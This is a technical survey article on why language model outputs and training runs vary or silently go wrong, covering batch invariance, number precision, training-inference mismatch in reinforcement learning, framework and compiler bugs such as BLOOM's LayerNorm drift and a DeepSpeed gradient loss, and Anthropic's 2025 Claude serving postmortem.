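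These servers lack batch invariance, the property that an input's result does not depend on which or how many other inputs share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each always adds in the same order. In attention, for example, a model combines information from all the earlier tokens. A standard program might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, one for each of four processors, but use a different number of parts when the batch changes. The lab's version always uses blocks of 256 tokens, which gives three full blocks and one of 232.

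With the new code, all 1,000 completions were identical, but it was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new code. After the lab improved the attention part of the new code, the time fell to 42 seconds.

### Twelve ways to run the same test

The type and number of chips can affect rounding, as batch size does. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero. They used every combination of two types of chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32, for a total of 12 conditions. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 conditions on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems.

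| Model | Accuracy in points (bf16 / fp16 / fp32) | Answer length in tokens (bf16 / fp16 / fp32) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

Reasoning models varied more, partly because their longer answers leave more chances for the two most likely tokens to switch order. The researchers also found that, in these models, those two tokens often had very similar probabilities.

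The largest figure, 9.15 points, is equivalent to fewer than three AIME problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in bf16. Yet the text of more than 90% of its answers differed between conditions, compared with 2.2% in fp32. A model's score can therefore stay stable while its individual answers vary a lot, as also happened with different training seeds.

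Running a model entirely in fp32 takes about twice as much memory and time as bf16. Yuan and colleagues proposed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 and converts each one to fp32 just before using it. It used 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. For tests that use random sampling, they recommend averaging several runs and reporting the spread.

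Greater precision makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. When Qi and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on AIME 2024 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it scored 22.6% in bf16, 20.1% in fp16 and 22.3% in fp32.

Switching serving programs can matter more than any of this. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five such programs and a reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts, precision and chip the same and sent one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

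Rounding explains only part of this range, which the researchers traced both to numerical effects and to default settings that vary between programs. The lowest score came from the program Ollama, and without it the range shrinks from 16.6 points to 4.9. For another model, Qwen3 4B, all the GSM8K scores were within 0.4 points of each other. The researchers also examined 35,000 publications on machine learning and found that few named the program used.

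### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both vLLM and SGLang now offer batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's version less than a month after the Thinking Machines Lab analysis. In one test, the developers mixed prompts of different lengths taken from the same long text. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one for each prompt. The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with its two faster attention programs.

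SGLang's mode is still off by default, according to the program's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes that program's mode as a beta version. vLLM's mode at first worked only on two recent series of NVIDIA chips, but it now also works on older NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel chips.

More recent measurements suggest that batch invariance can slow a busy server a lot. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When just one of the requests needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues found that the time to generate one token for each of 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds in batch-invariant mode.

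Several groups have therefore tried to keep the fast code and control the batch's shape instead. Most operations give an input the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch size stays fixed. CoRun, the system by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch to a constant size while generating the answers. This reduced the time per step to 32.6 milliseconds. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's shape. In its tests, this added 5.4–6.9% to vLLM's normal running time, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

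LLM-42 generates text in the normal way, then recomputes recent tokens in groups of fixed size and discards any that don't match. It does this only for requests that need repeatable answers, so the others avoid the extra computation. For more than half of the requests, it never had to discard a token.

All these methods have limits. Zhao and colleagues guarantee the same answer whatever other requests are running, but only if the type of chip, the number of chips and the software version stay the same. A software update can also break batch invariance without failing the usual tests. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) warns that this can happen when AI agents write faster code for chips. Tests of such code check whether its results are close to a reference, so code can pass even if its results change slightly with batch size.

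### The mismatch in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, rounding can affect the weights as well as the answers. Training makes the tokens in answers with above-average scores more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. To save time, developers usually generate the answers with a serving program such as vLLM and compute the weight updates with a separate training program. Both programs load the same weights, but they round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

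Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the generating program, $\pi(y)$ its probability in the training program, and $A(y)$ the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The training program should average $A(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$, but the answers it receives come from $\mu$. The average is therefore biased. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each answer a weight:

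$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, A(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

If an answer has a probability of 20% in the generating program and 10% in the training program, it appears twice as often as it should, and a weight of one half corrects for this. The weight for a whole answer is the product, over its tokens, of the training probability divided by the generating probability. If the training program's probability were 0.1% higher for each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would be $1.001^{1000}$, or about 2.7. Long answers can therefore have extreme weights, which make the updates very noisy.

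In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through without such a correction. It ran smoothly when the lab either used importance weights or made the two programs' probabilities bitwise identical.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse. The researchers built VeXact, a generating program that exactly matches the training program's probabilities, and compared it with vLLM. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280, then its average score on a set of test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the score rose to 0.534.

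A smaller model failed less obviously. Its average score on the training problems fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while a standard measure of how much the updates were changing the model looked normal. This measure compared only the training program's probabilities before and after the updates, so it could not detect differences between that program's probabilities and the generating program's. These differences were also larger for tokens in below-average answers than in above-average ones, so they didn't cancel out like random noise.

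Comparing the two programs directly is more informative. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch between the programs grew before runs collapsed. In Bajaj's terms, the smaller model's failure was incidental, because a team could have detected it by comparing probabilities that both programs can compute.

### Remedies for the mismatch

Qi and colleagues compared several remedies on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved 20–80% of the time. With a sound training method, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them. Where the table gives two figures, they come from different training frameworks.

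| Method | Format | Best accuracy on the training problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the mismatch | bf16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| A weight for each token, with an upper limit | bf16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| A weight for each answer, leaving out extreme cases | bf16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Higher precision in both programs | fp16 | 99% | Stable |

Switching both programs to fp16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Fp16 has a narrow range, so training programs have to multiply the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. Common frameworks do this automatically. The researchers acknowledge that some values in extremely large models might still exceed the range.

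Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token, and that can change the token's probability a great deal. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding errors accounted for most of the small differences between the generation and training programs, while differences in which experts were used made large differences much more common. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to record the experts used during generation and reuse them in training.

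Yu and colleagues instead improved the limits on the weights. The same numerical discrepancy changes the ratio a lot for an improbable token but hardly at all for a probable one, so a fixed limit mostly affects improbable tokens. They let the limit vary with the token's probability $p$ in the training program:

$$\text{weight} = \min\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu},\; 1 + \lambda(1-p)\right)$$

Here $\pi/\mu$ is the ratio for a single token and $\lambda$ is a constant the developer chooses. The method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of the three mixture-of-experts models tested.

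Researchers disagree about how much weights can achieve. Qi and colleagues argue that weights leave a "deployment gap", because training improves the model as the training program runs it, while users get the model as the serving program runs it. However, in the VeXact experiments, one combination of methods came close to the results obtained without any mismatch. It limited the weights of individual tokens and discarded answers with a large total mismatch. The experiments tested only one small model on mathematics, and the researchers could use VeXact to check whether their limits were working. A team without such a reference would have to choose its limits largely by trial and error.

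### Whether repeatable answers hide too much

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to making deterministic inference the norm. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, they argue, and a single fixed answer hides the model's uncertainty, other ways of solving a problem, and rare but dangerous outputs. They gave 17 models reworded questions from four language tests and compared one answer at temperature zero with the majority vote of ten answers at temperature 0.7. On the reworded questions, Claude kept 85–91% of its accuracy on the originals with the majority vote, depending on the test, and 79–82% with the single answer.

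This argument supports sampling several answers but has little bearing on batch invariance. A vote among ten answers has an advantage over a single attempt, and a temperature of zero hides the other possible answers whether or not the server's rounding is consistent. Joshi and colleagues themselves consider deterministic modes indispensable for debugging, regression tests and some reinforcement learning.

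Answers can also be both varied and repeatable. At temperatures above zero, a program uses random numbers to choose each token, and SGLang lets users set a separate seed for every request. Changing the seed gives a different answer, which users can always reproduce by using that seed again. A safety tester could draw 1,000 varied answers, find a dangerous one and reproduce it exactly. vLLM supports this too, and its documentation includes an example with a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed.

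Variation from rounding is a poor substitute for sampling. In the Feynman experiment, rounding could swap the two continuations only if the model gave them similar probabilities, so ordinary sampling would have split the completions much more evenly between them. With rounding alone, 992 of the 1,000 completions used the same continuation.

The objection by Joshi and colleagues does apply to careless use of these modes. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 by default, so someone who repeats a question without changing the seed will get the same answer every time and may wrongly conclude that other answers are unlikely.

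## Bugs in training frameworks and compilers

Rounding changes a model's results even when the software works as intended. Bugs can change them too. A model often keeps improving despite a bug in its training program, so the bug can easily go unnoticed.

### Drifting weights in BLOOM-176B

On 11 March 2022, BigScience (2022), an open collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, began training BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. The training started on 384 chips of the Jean Zay public supercomputer. One chip could not hold the model, so the team divided the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, several copies of the whole set-up each process a different part of the data and synchronise after every step (Hugging Face, *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*). In tensor parallelism, the program cuts individual layers into slices and puts each on a different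 chip.

Some layers are too small to be worth splitting across chips. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers passing through the network and then multiplies them by learned weights. These weights make up less than 1% of the model, so splitting them would save little memory, and it would require extra communication. Every chip in a group therefore keeps a full copy.

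The copies should stay equal because they start equal and receive the same correction at every step. One part of that correction is gradient clipping, which shrinks an unusually large gradient $g$ to a maximum size $c$:

$$g_{\text{clipped}} = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

BigScience used an optimiser from DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many chips. Because of a bug, this optimiser clipped the gradients of the copied layers on only the first chip in each group. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and the gradient norm is 4, so clipping divides each gradient by 4. If the gradient for one LayerNorm weight is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.01, plain gradient descent lowers the weight by 0.002 on the first chip and by 0.008 on the others. Over thousands of steps, such differences make the copies diverge.

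The program raised no error, and the loss and accuracy looked normal, probably because the slices on each chip were learning alongside that chip's own copy of the LayerNorm weights and could adapt to it. The damage appears when the slices are merged into a single checkpoint, which holds only one version of each LayerNorm weight. Developers have to merge them before releasing a model or spreading it over a different number of chips. BigScience's developers found the drift only after 10 days, while investigating another error.

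Jiang and colleagues give conflicting figures for the repair time. In one place they say the problem took 12 days to diagnose and resolve, but in another they say it took 10 days to detect and nine more to merge the weights and limit the damage. The developers' discussion fits the longer figure better. In *Sync layer norm* (2022), a developer with the username thomasw21 proposed a workaround that averaged the copies on 24 March. The team was still correcting it on 25 March, two weeks after training began.

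The workaround had its own bug, because the function that added up the copies also overwrote the stored weights with the total. With four copies of a weight equal to 1, every copy would have become 4. The developer fixed this by duplicating the weights before adding them. The optimiser itself seems to have been fixed in a later version of DeepSpeed, whose long list of changes includes the item "Also clip all tp rank parameters" ("tp" stands for tensor parallelism).

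Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug with a small language model trained on code, using four-way tensor parallelism and two-way data parallelism. Merging the slices raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. The experiment was too small to show how much the bug would have damaged BLOOM, but it suggests that the damage grows as training continues.

A repeated seed forced Hugging Face to restart training SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens. The bug was almost the reverse of BLOOM's, in which weights that should have been equal were different. In SmolLM3, the chips in a group filled their slices of a weight matrix with the same random numbers, so the network started with many duplicate units. Comparing the weights across a group of chips early in training would have revealed either bug, so both failures were incidental in Bajaj's terms. Jiang and colleagues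 built TrainCheck, a tool that derives rules for such checks automatically.

### Where silent training errors come from

The same team collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. Seventy came from bug reports on GitHub, 16 from discussion forums, and two from companies' and research groups' accounts of large training runs.

| Location of the cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User code | 32% | A missing command to clear old gradients before each step |
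| Framework | 32% | Clipping on only one chip, as in BLOOM |
| Mathematical operations | 12% | An inaccurate matrix multiplication |
| Hardware | 12% | A faulty device or driver that corrupts memory |
| Compiler | 8% | Reuse of compiled code that no longer fits the program |
| Other | 4% | |

About two-thirds of the errors came from outside the user's own code, so careful programming by users would not have prevented them. The exact shares are less reliable because Jiang and colleagues searched for reports with words such as "silent" and kept only clearly diagnosed errors that they could probably reproduce. Their sample leaves out errors that nobody noticed and may under-represent faults that are hard to reproduce, which probably include many hardware faults.

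The survey also uses "silent" broadly. In one case, a user's program resized images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 224 by 224. Each image had about 21 times as many pixels as intended, which made every training step much slower. The loss and accuracy kept changing, so the user had no obvious sign of a mistake.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a system that Amazon uses to check training, cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks. In that study, 24.3% of the bugs produced incorrect results without a crash.

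Engineers may have trouble finding a bug even after they suspect one. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run that used more than a thousand chips to train a model that processes images and text. After more than 3,000 steps, an unusual gradient norm triggered an alert. Experts spent five days repeating experiments, changing settings and swapping routines without finding the cause.

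The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. It affected the routine that computes gradients for the embedding table, where the model stores a list of numbers for each token. With certain rare combinations of tokens, the routine corrupted a few rows of the table on one chip. The next step read the corrupted rows and spread the error to other chips. At the first step where the faulty run differed from a correct one, its loss was off by only 0.00001. Zhou and colleagues found the bug by comparing intermediate results from two runs to find the first mismatch.

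### The gradient-accumulation error

A widespread error in fine-tuning came from how programs averaged the loss. When a batch is too large for a chip's memory, the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients and updates the weights once. The result should be the same as if the chip had processed the whole batch at once.

Suppose one portion has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 3.0, and another has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. Many programs averaged the two means:

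$$\frac{3.0 + 1.0}{2} = 2.0$$

If all the tokens count equally, the mean is much lower:

$$\frac{10 \times 3.0 + 100 \times 1.0}{10 + 100} = \frac{130}{110} \approx 1.18$$

The error also affects what the model learns. The first method gives each token in the short portion a weight of 1/20 in the average and each token in the long portion a weight of 1/200. The model therefore adjusts ten times as much to a token in the short portion as to one in the long portion.

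The two methods agree when every portion has the same number of tokens, which explains how the error could survive for so long, according to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning programs inherited the faulty method from pretraining, where developers pack text into sequences of equal length. In fine-tuning, the examples vary in length and the loss normally covers only the response, so the error affects almost every step.

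Limozin and colleagues cite two blog posts from October 2024 that documented the problem, one by Daniel Han and Michael Han for Unsloth and one by a team at Hugging Face. The same distortion occurs in data parallelism if each chip averages its own tokens before the program averages across chips. Limozin and colleagues found it in the training frameworks OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory and in early versions of verl. The fix is to add up the losses and the token counts over all portions and chips, then divide only once. Verl made this change in November 2025, more than a year after the blog posts. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had the error when Limozin and colleagues published their paper in April 2026. By then, they had submitted a correction to OpenRLHF.

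### Lost gradients and misleading comparisons

Limozin and colleagues also found a more harmful bug, which entered DeepSpeed in a September 2024 update. To save memory on the graphics chips, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser on the computer's main processor, but it must then copy the gradients there before each weight update. After the September change, it copied them only after the first micro-batch. The chips still computed gradients for the other micro-batches, but these never reached the optimiser. If a team split each batch into eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of its training data had no effect on the weights.

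The researchers measured the effects of both bugs by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on worked solutions. They trained each version with three seeds and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge test.

| Training software | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 | 0.9 |
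| Lost gradients corrected | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl, a separate program | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Losing the gradients clearly harmed the model. The effect of the averaging error on scores is less certain, because correcting that error alone raised the average score by less than one standard deviation, and each average comes from only three runs. The correction did make the loss vary less from step to step.

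The lost gradients also made the gradient norm much too low. This was obvious in comparison with a correct run, but a team with only the faulty version would have seen a steady norm and a falling loss. The model still learned something useful from the remaining data, so its benchmark scores looked plausible.

These plausible scores misled other researchers. The standard way to train a reasoning model is to fine-tune it on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning. Several research groups had proposed "mixed-policy" methods that combine the two stages, and reported better results than the standard approach. They trained their new methods in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, but some of the fine-tuned models they used for comparison came from affected programs. The bug therefore lowered the scores of those fine-tuned models but not the scores of the new methods.

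With correct software, the standard approach scored 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method. With Llama-3.1-8B, on a slightly smaller set of benchmarks, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. Earlier researchers had reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow long instructions that worked for Qwen, so they gave it a simpler version. After correct fine-tuning, it followed the long version without trouble, so the apparent limit of the model may have been a result of the bug.

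Software bugs do not explain all of the earlier results. The group behind SRFT, the best mixed method, had fine-tuned its comparison model with a learning rate ten times lower than the other groups used. Repeating that fine-tuning with the higher rate and other adjusted settings raised the average by 5.5 points, about as much as fixing both bugs. Two of the other groups did not publish enough detail to show exactly which software settings they had used. SRFT also kept a small lead on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 against 59.9. A mixed method might still improve a correctly fine-tuned model, but none of the groups had tried this.

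### Errors in reinforcement learning with TRL

The right way to average a loss depends on the training method, as a problem in Hugging Face's TRL library shows. TRL includes GRPO, a method that generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. These differences, called advantages, add up to zero.

Suppose a 10-token answer has an advantage of +1 and a 100-token answer has an advantage of −1. If the program averages within each answer first, both answers count equally, and the total is zero. If it averages over all the tokens, the result is

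$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 100 \times (-1)}{110} \approx -0.82,$$

so the longer answer dominates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, lists averaging over all tokens as a trap in TRL because it introduces a bias related to length. One symptom is a loss that isn't zero in a simple setting where it should be. In ordinary fine-tuning, however, averaging over all tokens is the correction for the October 2024 error. The guide advises users to choose the averaging method explicitly instead of relying on the default.

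Another averaging mistake caused the TRL bug that Bajaj describes, in which a single line replaced each token's probability ratio with the average ratio for the sequence. Let $r_t$ be the ratio for token $t$, $k_t$ the penalty for that token and $T$ the number of tokens. The program should have used the average of the products $r_t k_t$, but it used the product of the two averages, $\bar r \bar k$. The difference is the covariance of the ratios and the penalties:

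$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t k_t - \bar r\,\bar k = \operatorname{Cov}(r, k)$$

For two tokens with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 and penalties of 0.1 and 0.3, the correct value is 0.25, but the faulty program gives 0.20. If both ratios are 1, the two values are equal. The error is small when the two models that define the ratio give similar probabilities, and grows when their probabilities diverge on the tokens with large penalties. A test on a model that had barely changed could easily have missed it. The 2026 correction restored the separate ratio for each token.

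Some GRPO failures come from a combination of settings rather than a mistake in any one line of code. In tests described in *Defeating the trainer-generator*, a model failed to learn when the training program used fp32 throughout, the program generating the answers used bf16, and the learning rate was 1e-6. It learned when both programs used fp32 or when the learning rate was ten times higher. A user could not tell from the failed run's reward curve whether to look for a bug or change the precision.

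### Silent bugs in the PyTorch compiler

PyTorch normally runs a model's operations one at a time. To speed this up, its compiler, torch.compile, records the operations as a graph, simplifies the graph, merges some of the operations and generates code for the particular chip. Each step should leave the results unchanged, apart from small rounding differences.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* reports that 138 of the 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports in the year to April 2025 concerned the compiler. In 57 of these, compiled models gave wrong results. The researchers also examined 2,542 reports from a two-year period that mentioned the compiler. They found 116 bugs that gave wrong results without an error, had a clear cause and had been confirmed by PyTorch's developers. They sorted most of these bugs into six kinds.

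| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the user's program | 18 | The program replaces addition with multiplication, but the compiled version still adds, so 3 and 3 give 6 instead of 9 |
| Reusing an outdated graph | 5 | A model that should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 returns 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Breaking an operation into the wrong steps | 21 | The compiler mishandles a negative value for one setting |
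| Generating wrong code for the chip | 23 | The code leaves out a special case and uses a less accurate formula |
| Mishandling changes to data in memory | 25 | A change to data under one name does not carry over correctly to a second name for the same data |
| Confusing the layout of data in memory | 14 | An operation expects the numbers in a different order |

The most common kind of bug comes from saving memory by giving two names to the same numbers, or to overlapping parts of them, and then changing the numbers without making a copy. The compiler has to track every name. If it misses one, part of the program continues with old values or changes the wrong ones.

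Some bugs arise because the compiler removes operations that seem to have no effect. In one case, it removed a command that set the seed for random numbers. The model doesn't use any output from this command, but the seed determines later random choices. The compiler could therefore ignore a seed that a researcher had set.

A short test may not be enough to catch these bugs. In the example with the repeated 5s, the compiled model gave the right answer four times before it began to reuse an outdated graph. Jiang and colleagues describe a related bug that could stop a model from updating if the program ran one step without computing gradients. Someone looking at the whole run could see that the model had stopped learning, but without a record of the loss at each step, it was hard to tell when.

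A compiler bug also prevented an OLMo training run from converging. The compiler gave no error message, but the loss curve showed that something was wrong. Bugs that cause smaller errors are more likely to remain hidden.

Five leading test tools together found only 33.8% of the compiler bugs in the researchers' benchmark, and none of those in the first two rows of the table. Compiler bugs should be easier to detect than most silent bugs, because the program's results can be compared with those of the same program without compilation. But most of the tools compile a model once and check it once, so they cannot detect an error that appears after several runs. They also generate tests mainly from mathematical operations, although many programs went wrong because of ordinary Python commands or changes to PyTorch's settings.

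The researchers built AlignGuard, which uses a language model to add these neglected situations to existing tests. It found 23 new bugs in recent versions of the compiler. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, marked 14 as high priority and had fixed 10 by the time the paper appeared. This shows that the older tools missed real bugs, but not how many remain.

### How an update adds or removes a bug

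An update can be correct for the most common settings and wrong for others, as in the DeepSpeed bug from September 2024. The command that copied the gradients ran only for the first micro-batch. A test with one micro-batch per update would have passed, because nothing was missing. The bug occurred only when users combined two memory-saving options, gradient accumulation and an optimiser on the main processor. Users with little memory are especially likely to do this.

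A later TRL update had a similar effect in reinforcement learning. TRL can put vLLM, the program that generates answers, to sleep during weight updates so that training and generation fit on the same chips. *What Broke & Why* reports that the updated TRL did not send vLLM the new weights when waking it. Training kept changing the model's weights, but the answers used for training did not come from the updated model. The reward never improved, and no warning appeared. Users had to return to an earlier version or install a fix.

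Tanaka's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* also describes an update that removed bugs, in this case two that affected DeepSpeed when it trained in bf16 without its usual method of dividing the optimiser's data among chips. In fp16 training, programs multiply the loss by a number and then divide the gradients by the same number. DeepSpeed was dividing the bf16 gradients by 65,536 without having multiplied the loss. It also failed to clear the gradients after each step, so old gradients carried over into later steps.

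Fixing a bug can make results hard to compare. Suppose a team fine-tuned a model with the faulty version of DeepSpeed, then updated the library before testing a new data set. In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, correcting the lost gradients raised the average score by about five points. The team could easily credit a similar improvement to its new data. To avoid this mistake, it would have to repeat the first run with the new software.

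Keeping an old version avoids new bugs but preserves existing ones. In tests of PyTorch, *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* found 31 previously unreported silent bugs, 74% of which had been in the library for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common way to test such libraries, would have missed 96% of the bugs, often because both gave the same wrong result.

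Bugs can also arise when components that work on their own are combined. Wen and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning software in which half of the bugs involving several libraries appeared in a different library from the one that caused them. If a framework is written for a newer version of a library than the one installed, for example, the results may change without an error message. A framework may also format conversations differently from the way the model's original developers did, or include the wrong tokens in the loss.

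In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues tested five models on up to three training frameworks, in 13 combinations. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. They counted a problem once for each framework where it occurred, so the number of distinct mistakes may be lower. Four of the five models had come out in 2026 and included new types of layers that few people had trained before. Older models may have fewer problems because their users have had more time to find them.

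## Changes in the software that serves a finished model

Software can make a model's answers worse even after training has ended. Most people use large models through a company that runs them on its own servers. The company can replace parts of its software at any time without changing the model's name.

### From fixed weights to an answer

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe how Microsoft serves language models. A gateway accepts each request, a load balancer sends it to suitable servers, and an inference engine loads the weights and runs the model. Several choices along the way affect the answer:

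- The prompt template combines the user's message, earlier messages and the company's own instructions (the system prompt) into one sequence of tokens.
- Routing rules determine which servers handle the request, and servers can differ in their chips and settings.
- Compiled code carries out the model's calculations on a particular chip.
- The number format affects rounding.
- Token-selection settings determine how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities.

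Programs often discard unlikely tokens before picking the next token at random. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5%, top-p sampling with $p = 0.99$ keeps the first three.

Many serving failures are obvious. Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025 that the company had rated as severe. About 74% produced an HTTP 500 server error, and only about five incidents involved invalid output from a wrong configuration. But a fault that makes some answers slightly worse might never be included in a sample of severe incidents.

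### Misrouted requests and stray characters in Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips, and sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company attributes the problems entirely to infrastructure bugs and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

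On 5 August, the system began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more ordinary requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

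Misrouting affected users unevenly because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the message before. Some people therefore got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. If each request had carried an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 requests would have had a 33% chance of at least one misrouted request, but almost no chance of ten. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

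A separate fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its servers that use Google's TPU chips. A feature meant to speed up calculations occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

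### How a workaround hid a compiler fault

The remaining fault affected token selection on TPUs. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had found that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which it should always choose that token. They added a workaround for this case.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude computes next-token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works in fp32, so the XLA compiler may convert some operations to fp32 to save time. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could then give different results. In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4995, which bf16 rounds to 0.5. If one operation returns a maximum of 0.5 and another keeps only tokens whose fp32 probability is at least 0.5, the second operation removes that token.

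In August 2025, the engineers traced the mismatch to a default compiler setting. They rewrote the token-selection code to fix it and deployed the new version on 26 August, although another part of the postmortem gives 25 August. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

This exposed a different fault in the code's approximate top-k operation, which finds the most probable tokens quickly and should make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. The old workaround had been hiding this fault too, without anyone knowing.

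| Period | Precision mismatch | Workaround | Fault in approximate top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to August 2025 | Present | In place | Hidden |
| From 26 August 2025 | Fixed | Removed | Exposed |
| After the final repair | Fixed | No longer needed | Avoided by using exact top-k |

An answer can remain fluent even when the program drops the most likely token. In the example with four tokens, dropping the one at 60% would leave those at 30% and 9.5% as the main candidates. Rescaling would raise their probabilities to about 76% and 24%, so the program would still write a plausible word.

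The fault was also hard to reproduce, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then switched to exact top-k, having found that it was no longer much slower than the approximation. The switch could slightly change some answers, and Anthropic noted that a few users might need to adjust their top-p setting.

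### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

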